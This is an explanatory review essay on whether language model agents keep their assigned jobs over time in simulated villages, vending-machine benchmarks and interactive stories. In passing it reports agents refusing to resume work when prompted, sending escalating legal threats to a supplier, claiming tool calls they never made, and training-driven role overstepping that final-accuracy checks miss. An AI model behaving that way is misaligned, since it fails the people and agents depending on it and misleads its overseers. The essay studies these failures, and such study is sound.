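# Do language model agents keep their assigned jobs when other agents depend on them?

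## What it means for a language model agent to have a job

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. A language model agent is that program run repeatedly, with tools for acting and stored notes, so that it can work at a task for hours or weeks. Developers give such agents jobs. In a software team, one agent plans, another writes code and another reviews it. In a simulated town, agents farm, keep shop or settle disputes. Other agents use the output of these jobs, so a failure in one place causes a shortage somewhere else. The evidence so far conflicts on how reliably agents keep doing their jobs.

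### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the surroundings and the latest message. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or, in a simulated village, walking to the mill. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

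Each request in Codex is stateless, so every call includes the full history. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has only the text it receives to work from, and that text must include its job. A farmer agent is a farmer because the harness gives the model a description of a farmer's work at every step.

The text cannot exceed the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) for input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill this window, and the model's performance declines well before then. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" to describe how models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens in the window rises, though the decline is steeper in some models than in others.

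Harnesses have two main ways to deal with a limited context window. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, and the agent continues from it. Memory here means notes that the agent writes to a file or database outside the window and retrieves later. Both involve choosing what to keep, and a careless summary can drop a detail that turns out to matter. In Codex, compaction leaves the main standing instructions alone but rewrites the history that contains the agent's promises to colleagues.

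### The role specification

A role specification is the text that tells an agent what its job is. *Echoing* (2025), a study of conversations between agents, prints its template, which contains an identity statement, the date, a goal (maximise a utility score, which stands for the agent's commission), instructions for the domain, and private details that the agent must not reveal. Other specifications are much less detailed. For *Emergence World*, a simulated town, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) drew each agent's role from a list of ten that included scientist, engineer, conflict mediator and resource strategist.

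In that town, an agent's role influences how it describes its function but doesn't change which actions it can take. The software sets the hard limits. For example, agents can vote only at the town hall, and a voting call made anywhere else fails "regardless of what the agent reasons or asserts".

The probabilities show why text can bias an agent without blocking it. A model draws each next token from a probability distribution. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, compare the distribution under a role prompt, s_r, with the one under a neutral prompt, s_0. For a token v after a history h, they define the role's contribution as

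u(h, v) = log p(v | h, s_r) − log p(v | h, s_0),

which rearranges to

p(v | h, s_r) = p(v | h, s_0) × e^u(h, v).

The role prompt multiplies the model's default probabilities, raising some and lowering others. In an invented example, a village agent with no role would go next to the field with probability 0.10 and to the tavern with probability 0.30. A farmer's role specification multiplies the first by six and divides the second by six, which gives 0.60 and 0.05. The tavern is now unlikely but still possible, because the multiplier e^u is never zero. If these probabilities stayed the same over forty such choices, the farmer would have an 87% chance of visiting the tavern at least once.

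The odds that an agent does its assigned job may change over a conversation. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, point out that in a long group conversation the role prompt stays the same length while the shared history, full of other agents' planning and checking, grows. They suspect that this imbalance leads agents to imitate each other's functions.

### Role, persona and self-chosen work

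A functional role is a set of duties whose output other agents use, whereas a persona is a character or manner of speaking. "You are a gruff old miller who loves proverbs" gives an agent a persona, while "Grind the day's wheat, check it for mould, deliver the flour by noon" gives it a role. Prompts often mix the two. Tools do not always distinguish one role from another. In a list of common team roles in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the tester has a test runner and the researcher has web search, but the planner, reviewer and critic have no tools, so only their prompts distinguish them.

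Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested the effects of job titles and written procedures separately, using GPT-4o-mini on five data-analysis datasets. Telling the model that it was a data scientist, researcher, analyst or engineer barely changed its results compared with giving it no role. On the Yelp dataset, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, was 41.9 with or without a title. An expert's written procedure raised it to 96 without a title and 100 with one. The study tested only one small model, and Orogat and colleagues say that models that follow instructions better might respond differently.

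Persona text does affect how a model carries out a task, though. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had given a model a profession, and ran each request with and without that persona on eight models. With the persona, seven of the eight wrote with more expert depth, but all eight became worse at following explicit, checkable instructions such as word counts and required keywords, by 17 to 30 points. Job duties are mostly explicit instructions, so writing a job description as a character sketch may make an agent worse at following them.

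*LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) defends the opposite approach, in which an agent enacts its role through a persona description. It grants that formal institutional roles provide firmer structure, but argues that they suit open-ended interaction less well. That may be right for believable conversation. But to tell whether work gets done, we need to be able to separate an agent's duties from its voice, because it can keep one and lose the other, as when a miller keeps quoting proverbs after it has stopped producing flour.

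Some agents pick their own jobs. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested a protocol in which agents take turns in a fixed order, read the finished work of those before them, and then choose a role for that task or sit it out. Eight agents produced 5,006 distinct roles this way. The Minecraft agents in *Project Sid* (2024) also developed specialised roles without being assigned them. An agent whose role lasts for one task has little to abandon, so asking whether it keeps its role makes sense only where somebody expects the role to outlast the task.

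### Three ways to fail at a job

Imagine a village where a farmer grows wheat, a miller grinds it, a baker makes bread and a shopkeeper sells it.

- *Abandonment*: the farmer leaves the field in mid-season to organise a festival and does not return.
- *Overstepping*: the baker, impatient for flour, walks into the mill and starts grinding, with the miller standing there ready to work.
- *Neglect*: the miller grinds and delivers on time but no longer checks the grain for mould.

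Role drift means departing from the assigned role in any of these ways. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. Maliha and colleagues define it as a breach, in a single turn, of an agent's "role contract", which lists required and prohibited behaviours. One part of their score adds the number of prohibited behaviours that occurred to the number of required ones that did not. Counting prohibited behaviours covers much of overstepping, and counting missed requirements covers neglect. Abandonment would appear as a long run of missed requirements, though on any single turn it would look just like neglect.

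Cao and colleagues use "drift" to mean a change caused by training. They rewarded systems of cooperating models only for correct final answers. In one system, a model whose job was to split questions into parts for a second model to solve overstepped by beginning to put the answers in the parts. In another, a model that was supposed to answer from retrieved passages neglected its job by increasingly ignoring them and relying on what it had memorised. Final accuracy rose in both systems, so someone checking only the final answers would not have noticed the drift. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) gives a plainer example of overstepping, in which an assistant with a non-clinical role issues a probable diagnosis and a specific drug regimen.

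Role persistence is how long an agent keeps doing the same role's work, while role adherence is how closely its actions at a given moment match the role's duties and limits. The miller who skips the mould check scores well on persistence and badly on adherence. The farmer may have had perfect adherence until the morning of the festival. None of these terms settles whether an agent did wrong. If the miller were missing, the baker's grinding would help the village. It would count as cover, which means that one agent does the work while the assigned agent is away or failing.

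### Smallville and the kinds of evidence

Software villages of this sort go back to Smallville, a town of 25 agents described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The agents ran on an early ChatGPT model, and each began as one paragraph of text. John Lin's paragraph, for example, describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, has a wife and son, and holds some opinions about his neighbours. The software split each paragraph into phrases and stored them as the agent's first memories.

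From then on, the software recorded everything the agent perceived in a *memory stream*, a time-stamped list in plain English. The list soon outgrew the context window, so the software scored each memory for recency, importance and relevance, and passed only the highest-scoring ones to the model. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last retrieved, so a memory untouched for two game days kept about 79% of its raw recency score. The model rated importance from 1 to 10. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the present situation. The software rescaled the three scores and weighted them equally.

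The model also used the stream for *reflection* and *planning*. Two or three times a day, it reflected by taking the 100 latest memories, proposing questions about them and writing general conclusions, such as that a certain student is dedicated to his research. These conclusions went into the stream as new memories. To plan, the model sketched the day in five to eight blocks and then broke them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent would repeat actions, such as eating lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00.

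Park and colleagues removed components of the design to see what each contributed. A hundred human evaluators ranked interview answers by believability. On a rating scale similar to the one for chess players, the full design scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without access to the memory stream. The study measured how convincing the agents sounded but did not measure whether John Lin's customers got their medicine.

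A job in Smallville was also weaker than a standing instruction. It began as a few memories, and Park and colleagues expected an agent's summary of itself to change as it gained more. They saw something like this in Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café. She rarely turned down other agents' ideas for her party, and over time their interests shaped her own.

Evidence on role-keeping comes from three kinds of study. Simulated societies, which descend from Smallville, give agents plenty of other things to do, so they can abandon their jobs, but it is often hard to tell how much anyone needed the work. Long-running benchmarks put an agent in charge of something like a shop for simulated weeks or months and score the result exactly, though with a single agent there may be nobody who depends on its work. Agents in work teams do depend on each other, since the tester needs the coder's code,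 but their tasks are usually short and they have little else to do. A low rate of abandonment in a work team is therefore weak evidence about how agents would behave in a simulated society.

### A chain of ten jobs

One agent depends on another if its work fails or suffers when the other's is not done. Dependence magnifies small lapses. Suppose, for illustration, that ten jobs form a chain in which each needs the one before it, and each agent independently does its job in 99% of periods. The whole chain works in 0.99^10 ≈ 90.4% of periods, so it fails almost one period in ten, although each agent misses only one in a hundred.

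If every job also has a substitute who is equally reliable and fails independently, a link breaks only when both fail, which happens in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of periods. The ten-link chain then works in 0.9999^10, or about 99.9%, of periods.

That second figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Agents in one town face the same shocks, and those that run on the same model also share its weaknesses. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of their town for 15 days with ten agents in each. Of the four towns that each ran on a single model, two finished with all ten agents alive and two with none. The fifth town, which mixed models, finished with three. We can't tell from these counts alone whether failures spread between agents or came from a flaw common to every copy of a model, but either way a substitute on the same model is likely to be down when the village needs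 it. If half of each job's failures come from a common cause that stops all the jobs and substitutes at once, the chain with substitutes works in about 99.5% of periods, and the village goes without bread about five times as often as it would if failures were independent.

One failure also makes the next more likely, because downstream agents can take a bad output in the shared conversation as settled fact, as Maliha and colleagues note. The arithmetic treats a job as either done or not done, which leaves out jobs done badly. It also assumes that the substitute notices the gap and has no job of its own to leave.

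How close a real group of agents comes to either figure depends on what the agents do with their jobs, and on that there are four views:

1. Agents keep their jobs when they can see what the others are doing.
2. Agents lose hold of a job as time passes, even if they began it well.
3. The model underneath an agent matters more to its conduct than the role that someone assigns to it.
4. Agents mostly stay at their posts, but do the wrong work there.

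## The view that agents keep their jobs when they can see what others are doing

An agent that knows its neighbour is farming has less reason to farm, and one that sees nobody guarding the village has a reason to start guarding. On this view, agents keep their jobs because none of them gains by switching once every job is filled and they can all see that it is. The best evidence for this comes from *Project Sid*, in which the company Altera described the Minecraft societies it ran in 2024. The agents used GPT-4o, which was new at the time, and older models could not match its progress in the game. This is an early result, from a system several generations behind today's.

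### How a villager picks its goals

Most agents make one model call at a time. The agents in *Project Sid* used an architecture called PIANO, which runs ten modules at once, including memory, goal generation, social awareness, talking and skill execution. Each module reads from and writes to a shared record of the agent's state at its own speed, so a fast module can respond to a threat while a slow one is still planning.

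Modules that run in parallel can contradict each other. In Altera's example, an agent named Bob asks another agent, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module replies "Sure thing!" while the module that controls her actions sends her off exploring, and Bob tries to mine with a pickaxe he never received. PIANO guards against this with a *cognitive controller*, a single module that makes the agent's high-level decisions and broadcasts them to the other modules. The designers choose the small part of the agent's state that reaches the controller, through what Altera calls a bottleneck. If they always include social information, the agent can always take other agents into account when it decides what to do.

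That information comes from the social awareness module, which keeps a profile of other agents' apparent goals and intentions. In a post about the project, Altera says the profile also covers their views and needs. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the agent also writes itself a *social goal*, such as mining oak planks for shelter. The prompt for this step includes the community's goal, the agent's traits, its current social goal and a summary of what everyone else is doing. The agent sees its social goal when it forms an intention, which the software turns into moves in the game. In a 20-minute run, an agent writes a social goal 120 to 240 times, and each time it could pick a different job.

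A separate experiment in *Project Sid* suggests that agents without social modules still learn something about their neighbours, but less than agents with them. In four-hour runs with 50 agents, Altera compared how likeable each agent's written traits made it with how likeable the other agents found it. A one-point rise in the first measure went with a 0.37-point rise in the second when agents had the social modules, and a 0.16-point rise when they didn't.

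### Thirty identical villagers

For the specialisation experiment in *Project Sid*, Altera ran three 20-minute simulations, each with 30 agents in one village. Nobody gave the agents jobs, and their descriptions differed only in their names. Each agent was described as preferring to work alone and habitually letting others know what it was doing. They all remembered the same places (a town hall, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ore and some farmland) and shared the community goal of surviving and creating an efficient village.

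After the runs, GPT-4o inferred each agent's role from its social goals, taken in rolling sets of five. Five near-copies of a sentence about farming to secure the village's food were classified as the farmer role. One goal about breeding animals, followed by four about gathering wood, stone and iron, counted as a change from farmer to gatherer.

With the social awareness module, the villagers took on roles such as farmer, miner, engineer, guard, explorer and blacksmith, and each agent's role was "largely persistent across time". Without it, the agents' roles were much alike and did not last. Altera also ran villages that differed from the first only in the sentence stating the community's goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the village with a military goal, and curators and collectors only in the artistic one, so the agents were fitting their work to the village's goal rather than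 only reproducing a stock list of village trades.

The ablation is the main evidence for this view, because when agents could no longer see what others were doing, their jobs became both less varied and less persistent. A plausible explanation, which Altera did not test, is that agents that reason alike pick the same work unless something tells them apart. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of agents that coordinate without exchanging messages, calls this a "symmetry trap". In that study's method, agents are told apart by public roles that developers fix in advance. In Altera's village, the difference had to come from what each agent saw. Suppose that food is short. Thirty agents that ignore each other all go to farm, and once food is plentiful they all see that wood is short and leave for the forest, so they never divide the work and none of them keeps a job. If they notice each other, the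 first few to reach the field are enough to send the others elsewhere, and the shortages that would have drawn the farmers away never develop.

### Variety and persistence

The summary statistic for roles in *Project Sid* is entropy, which measures how evenly a population spreads itself over the available roles. If p is the share of agents in a role, then

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the roles. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A village in which everyone farms has an entropy of zero. A village of four with two farmers, a miner and a guard has

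H = −(½ log₂ ½ + ¼ log₂ ¼ + ¼ log₂ ¼) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

The formula contains the size of each group but not its members, so it takes no account of who is doing what. Here are two invented villages over four periods:

| Village | Agent | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Ada | farmer | farmer | farmer | farmer |
| Steady | Ben | farmer | farmer | farmer | farmer |
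| Steady | Cora | miner | miner | miner | miner |
| Steady | Dev | guard | guard | guard | guard |
| Restless | Ada | farmer | guard | miner | farmer |
| Restless | Ben | farmer | farmer | guard | miner |
| Restless | Cora | miner | farmer | farmer | guard |
| Restless | Dev | guard | miner | farmer | farmer |

Both villages have two farmers, a miner and a guard in every period, so both have an entropy of 1.5 bits. But nobody in the steady village ever changes jobs, while three of the four agents in the restless village change jobs from each period to the next.

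A second calculation distinguishes the steady village from the restless one by subtracting the average entropy of the agents' individual histories from the entropy of the whole village. In the steady village, each agent's history contains a single role and has zero entropy, so the difference is 1.5 bits. In the restless village, each agent spends half its time farming, a quarter mining and a quarter guarding, so the histories average 1.5 bits and the difference is zero. This difference is the mutual information between agent and role, or how much you learn about an agent's current job from knowing which agent it is.

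Altera's entropy figures therefore support the claim that social awareness made roles more varied. The evidence for persistence is a chart of each agent's role over time. *Project Sid* doesn't report the average time in a role or the number of switches. The labelling probably makes roles look more stable than they were. If the sets of five goals used for labelling advance one goal at a time, neighbouring sets share four goals, and a villager that stopped farming for ten seconds might keep its farmer label throughout.

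### What the villagers did

*Project Sid* labelled agents' roles from their stated goals, but an agent can state a goal without working towards it. The paper's action counts are good evidence that the labels also matched what agents did. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared the land, artists picked flowers, fishers crafted rods and boats, and guards crafted fences. Most actions were largely exclusive to one role.

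The counts are much weaker evidence of persistence, because Altera grouped them by role and not by agent. When a farmer turned gatherer, its later actions were counted under gatherers. The restless village in the table would therefore produce the same chart as the steady one, as long as whoever was farming at the time did farm work. Altera also rescaled the counts within and across roles to keep very common and very rare actions from distorting the chart. The rescaled chart shows which actions were typical of a role but not how much work anyone did, so a farmer that gathered seeds six times and then wandered about could look the same as one that never stopped working.

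Some of the labels are also puzzling, because builders appear in the action data even though the prompt for social goals told agents that they could not build and should not choose to be builders. Either some agents ignored the prompt or GPT-4o labelled them loosely. Altera acknowledges that some sets of goals fit two roles equally well, such as those of an "engineer" whose goals were all about automating a farm.

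The villagers also chose their jobs. An agent that takes up farming because it sees a need for food, and that may reconsider every few seconds, never has to do work it wouldn't have picked. If it stays, that is some evidence that agents keep their jobs, since it could easily have left. But it doesn't show how the same agent would treat a job a developer assigned to it.

A different experiment in *Project Sid* comes closer to that. To study taxation, Altera gave agents occupations in their role specifications. The builder's specification named the miners and crafters it relied on for materials and a merchant it could buy from. Every two minutes, a signal prompted 25 citizens to deposit part of their goods in community chests. Between these tax seasons, the citizens scattered to gather resources, but in several runs the guard stayed to protect the chests. Altera had chosen not to include agents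 that enforced the law, so the guard seems to have worked out for itself that it should protect them. This is a strong example of role-keeping, since the guard stayed at its post and took on a duty that its job implied. But it is an anecdote about one occupation in 20-minute runs, and Altera measured how much tax agents paid without recording whether the builder got its materials.

The specialisation experiment has the same gap. Farmers can keep farming while other villagers go hungry, and nobody measured whether the villagers who needed food or tools received them. Altera's own post on the project shows why this could matter. It describes a scenario in which a queen delegates jobs such as crafting an iron pickaxe to managers, who delegate them to workers. One agent failing to communicate is enough to send the others further and further from the original goal.

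### An instruction to stay put

The prompt that produced the social goals in *Project Sid* ends by asking the agent whether it wants to change its current goal. It then tells the agent to "Keep the same subgoal" unless it doesn't have one or has already accomplished it. Ensuring a stable food supply is an ongoing task, so a farmer with that goal who followed the instruction would farm until the run ended. At least some of the persistence that Altera saw may be the model following this instruction.

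Steering of this sort is common in simulated societies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies of such societies, used six language models to check the prompts for unnecessary steering, and the models flagged about half of the prompts. Among studies of collaboration and division of labour, only 27.8% met the audit's standard for neutral prompts. The auditors also reran some experiments without the steering. In one, about the spread of fake news, they deleted a line telling agents to show confirmation bias, and the share of agents that believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. The equivalent test for Altera's village would keep the summaries of what others are doing and delete the line about keeping the same subgoal.

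The ablation partly addresses this worry. The agents without social awareness also wrote social goals, and Altera published only one version of the prompt, so these agents may have received the same instruction to keep a goal. If they did, the instruction was not enough to make them keep one. Agents would have needed both a reason to settle on a distinct job and something to carry that choice from one decision to the next.

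### What carries a role forward

Later work fits this two-part reading. In Dochkina's experiments, agents that could read their colleagues' finished work did spread themselves over different roles, and the group did better for it. A pilot with eight agents compared four arrangements, and an LLM judge scored the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1:

| What each agent knew when it took a role | Quality |
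|---|---|
| The finished work of the agents before it | 0.724 |
| The role that a coordinator assigned to it | 0.640 |
| The roles that the others said they intended to take | 0.510 |
| The roles that agents had taken on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Seeing what others have done evidently helps more than hearing what they plan to do. But these agents had no reason to carry a role into the next task. They invented thousands of roles, and Dochkina's index of role stability was near zero. In another experiment, agents built up skill profiles and received work that matched them, and the index was 0.75 with four agents and 0.91 with 64. Roles varied in both experiments but persisted only in the one with skill profiles. The obvious difference is that those agents had a record that carried over from one task to the next.

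A persona can serve the same purpose as a record. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposes a number, the numbers must add up to a hidden target, and the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better when they divide up the correction. The agents never see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are.

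Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions and tested whether agents had settled into distinct parts. He measured how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, then compared a statistical model that gave each agent its own baseline, or its own rate of change, with one that treated the agents alike. Allowing for these differences improved the fit in more groups when each agent had a persona, and in more still when the prompt also told agents to think about what others might do. Agents can apparently hold a distinct part without seeing anyone if they start out different and have the others in mind. This weakens the literal form of the first view, but fits a looser form in which an agent needs only some model of its colleagues. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so steadier parts did not clearly help the groups.

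Training can also fix a role in the model's weights. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents, each with its own trained weights, in Cleanup, a game in which apples keep growing only if somebody cleans the river. Without any role labels, three agents became cleaners and ate no apples, three ate between 57 and 60 apples each, and one hardly moved. This was a division of labour in which the eaters depended on the cleaners. The same training recipe produced no coordination in Overcooked, a cooking game.

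### Two further ablations

*Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is the closest study to a repeat of Altera's ablation, but it found a milder effect. Agents that could learn from one another quickly developed strong, stable specialisations. Agents without social learning also specialised, but more slowly, less fully and less steadily. The designers had made the task asymmetric, which encouraged specialisation and may be why these agents needed less help from each other than Altera's identical villagers did.

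A second ablation seems to contradict Altera. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18 agents that divided their labour among three goods for 30 rounds. The agents had modules for reading each other's emotions, judging each other's conduct and tracking how close they were. The paper's "lock-in" score, which has a maximum of 1, levelled off at 0.97 when all agents had balanced skills and at 0.985 when different groups began with different strengths. In the balanced setting, the score was 0.98 with all three social modules removed. Ji and colleagues conclude that stable specialisation largely comes with the language model and does not need the social modules.

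The score can't bear that conclusion, however. It is the cosine similarity between an agent's preferences and its skills:

lock-in = (preferences · skills) / (|preferences| × |skills|).

An agent that is equally good at all three jobs, with skills (2, 2, 2), and mildly prefers the first good, with preferences (2, 1, 1), scores 8 / (√12 × √6) ≈ 0.94, although it has not specialised in anything. The formula also doesn't include how long an agent has been doing a job. Even a better measure of specialisation would not have settled the disagreement with Altera, because the ablation removed the agents' feelings and judgements about each other but left much of what they could see. Agents without social modules still exchanged proposals about who should do what.

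### Beyond twenty minutes

Project Sid's specialisation experiment lasted twenty minutes, which is one day in Minecraft. Akkil and colleagues contrast the 15 days of their own town with the four hours of Project Sid's longer runs, and their town ran more than a thousand times as long as the specialisation experiment. An agent that farms for one game day has not yet had a bad harvest, filled its context window or had its history summarised several times by the harness.

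Some later agent societies ran long enough for such problems to appear, but their studies measured other things. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. The agents' outputs became easier to tell apart over time, and the agents took different social positions in the group. The others addressed one agent most, another did the most to connect them, and a third stayed at the edge. Nobody's work depended on these positions.

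*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a society of tens of thousands of agents, open to the public since August 2025, in which agents apply for jobs and an AI mayor chooses among the qualified applicants. To qualify, an agent needs education, good enough housing and, for some jobs, particular goods. The agents' written portraits of themselves developed coherently across 484,823 recorded changes, but a portrait can stay coherent through several changes of job. Agents in this society also have reasons to stay in work that have little to do with watching their neighbours. They need wages to eat, and a cleaner that cannot qualify for anything better will probably remain a cleaner. The study's ablations, with 80 agents in each version, removed parts of the planner and did not change what the agents knew about one another.

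## The view that agents lose hold of a job over time

On this view, an agent gets worse at keeping to its job the longer it runs, even if the job is simple and the agent began it well. The twenty-minute runs in *Project Sid* were too short to show this. The best evidence comes from benchmarks and trials in which one agent does one job, usually shopkeeping, for simulated months or real weeks. In early 2025, that evidence seemed to support this view. Results from newer models have since overturned much of it, though some lapses remain.

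### Constant risk and growing risk

The share of agents still doing their jobs can keep falling even if no agent becomes less reliable. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per day of dropping its job for good. After 100 days, only about 37% are still working, though these are as reliable as they were on the first day. If agents that drop their jobs instead have a 50% chance each day of resuming them, about 98% will be working on any given day.

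A chart of how many agents are still working after a given number of days does not show separately whether the risk of a lapse grows and whether agents recover from one. People who say that agents drift over time usually mean that the risk grows. But a constant risk of a permanent lapse would also leave a village without bread, so recovery matters here as well as growing risk.

### A simulated vending machine

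*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent a single job, running a simulated vending machine at a profit. The agent began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It found suppliers through web search, ordered by email and set prices. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, stocked the machine and collected the cash. The first agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes in three databases. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

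| Operator | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

The debate began with these scores, which are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, and in its best run it tracked stock carefully and worked out that sales rose at weekends. In another run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

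The main models also used their tools less as the simulation went on, most noticeably after about day 120. This decline is weak evidence of a growing risk, because runs ended on different days, so the averages for late days include fewer active shops. Backlund and Petersson attribute much of the decline in the two best models to this effect.

The best-known lapse is the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, at about 18 simulated days, in which the agent abandoned its job entirely. It wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, so it could not stock the machine. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that the business had closed. When it found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness prompted it to continue, but it answered "The business is dead" and never went back to work in the several hundred remaining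 messages, although by its own count it still had $476.

### A false belief about a delivery

The worst o3-mini run and one of the Gemini 1.5 Pro runs began with much the same mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent assumed that the goods were already in storage, though they might not come until later in the day. It told its helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported an error because there was nothing to stock. The agent took the error to mean that something was broken and tried to fix it, whereas a person would probably have checked again in the afternoon.

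After that, the models' behavior differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and emailed the supplier legal threats every day. It first gave 30 days' notice and eventually shortened this to one second. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked its inventory only once, before the delivery.

The traces document this cause well, but nobody tested it by experiment. A version of the benchmark in which goods always arrived before the agent's morning would have shown how many of the collapses came from this one misreading. Running time also may not have had much to do with it. The agent could make this mistake from the first order, and a longer run gave it more chances because there were more orders, but the risk per order seems to have stayed about the same.

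### Why the agents rarely recovered

Repetition may explain why the lapses lasted. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing that it was advancing to the next day instead of making the tool call to do so. It continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. The harness added each reply to the history, so the model received a growing record of an agent describing tool calls without making them. Each of these messages probably made another like it more likely.

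This is a conjecture, although a good one. A direct test would delete the repeated messages from a stuck agent's history and see whether it went back to work. The closest case in the traces is a run by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agent declared that its business had failed, then did little but complain for hundreds of messages, at one point offering to search for cat videos. It resumed selling after it noticed the date on an old email and realized that its goods had arrived.

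Loops also appeared without any crisis. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. It seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, with no fee forcing it to act.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

The most popular explanation for drift is that the role specification loses influence as history accumulates in the prompt. A 600-token specification makes up 60% of the prompt when there are 400 tokens of history, but only 2% of a 30,000-token prompt and 0.3% of a 200,000-token one. If a model's attention to its instructions fell in roughly the same proportion, an agent assigned to run a shop would gradually stop doing that job. But attention may not fall this way, because training can teach a model to give its standing instructions extra weight wherever they appear.

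Vending-Bench partly tests this. Its window stopped growing at 30,000 tokens, so dilution could not get worse after that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled the window on day 51, on average, and its sales stopped on day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped 24 days before its window was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the whole explanation.

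The conclusion seems right, but the correlation is a poor reason for it. One model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its context window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even that doesn't establish the memory explanation, because both dates are in simulated days, and an agent that gets through many messages per day tends to reach both early. The data are also averages for each model, so they don't show what happened within a run.

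A full window could also cause forgetting, because each new message pushed out an old one. An agent might lose a supplier's address or the record that it had already ordered. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the window filled, as would be expected if forgetting were the cause. However, when Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with more memory. That counts against forgetting as the main problem and in favour of dilution, at least for one small model over five runs per setting.

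### Keeping promises in a story

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether an agent can keep long-term commitments in a task other than running a shop. The benchmark turns 100 film synopses into interactive stories. A narrator agent describes the world, responds to a player, and must keep three kinds of commitment. Some facts must stay true for a while (the player remains undercover until exposed), some events must happen in order (the betrayal comes after the alliance), and some goals must be reached (the player obtains the evidence). Another model plays a difficult player who tries to skip ahead or accuse a suspect without evidence. After each turn, LLM judges compare the narrator's text with a ledger of established facts. The run ends at the first confirmed contradiction, or if the narrator ignores what the player just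 did.

GPT-5.2, the best of six models, had 42% of its stories intact after 20 turns. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached the 100-turn limit without a contradiction. The judges seem reliable enough for this, since human experts disputed only four of the 100 GPT-4o mini results they reviewed.

The paper's numbers show no sign that GPT-5.2 loses hold of its job over time. The survival curve falls because a single contradiction ends a run, which is a stricter rule than most jobs have. Surviving 20 turns 42% of the time works out to a risk of about 4.2% per turn (0.958^20 ≈ 0.42), or one mistake in about 24 turns. If that risk had stayed constant, the runs would have lasted about 23 turns on average, but they lasted 33. Contradictions therefore became rarer per turn in the stories that got past the opening, perhaps because the easier stories were the ones that survived.

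Ma and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini with a cooperative player, and separately with HiAgent, a memory system that condenses older parts of the history into summaries. They report what share of runs ended in each kind of conflict. Since the runs differed in length, it is fairer to divide by the number of turns:

| Narrator and player | Average turns | Fact conflicts per 100 turns | Broken commitments per 100 turns | Player's action ignored, per 100 turns |
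|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, difficult player | 22 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, cooperative player | 46 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini with HiAgent, difficult player | 30 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The cooperative player more than doubled the average length of a run, so much of the apparent effect of time was due to pressure. Still, 81 of the 100 cooperative runs ended in a conflict.

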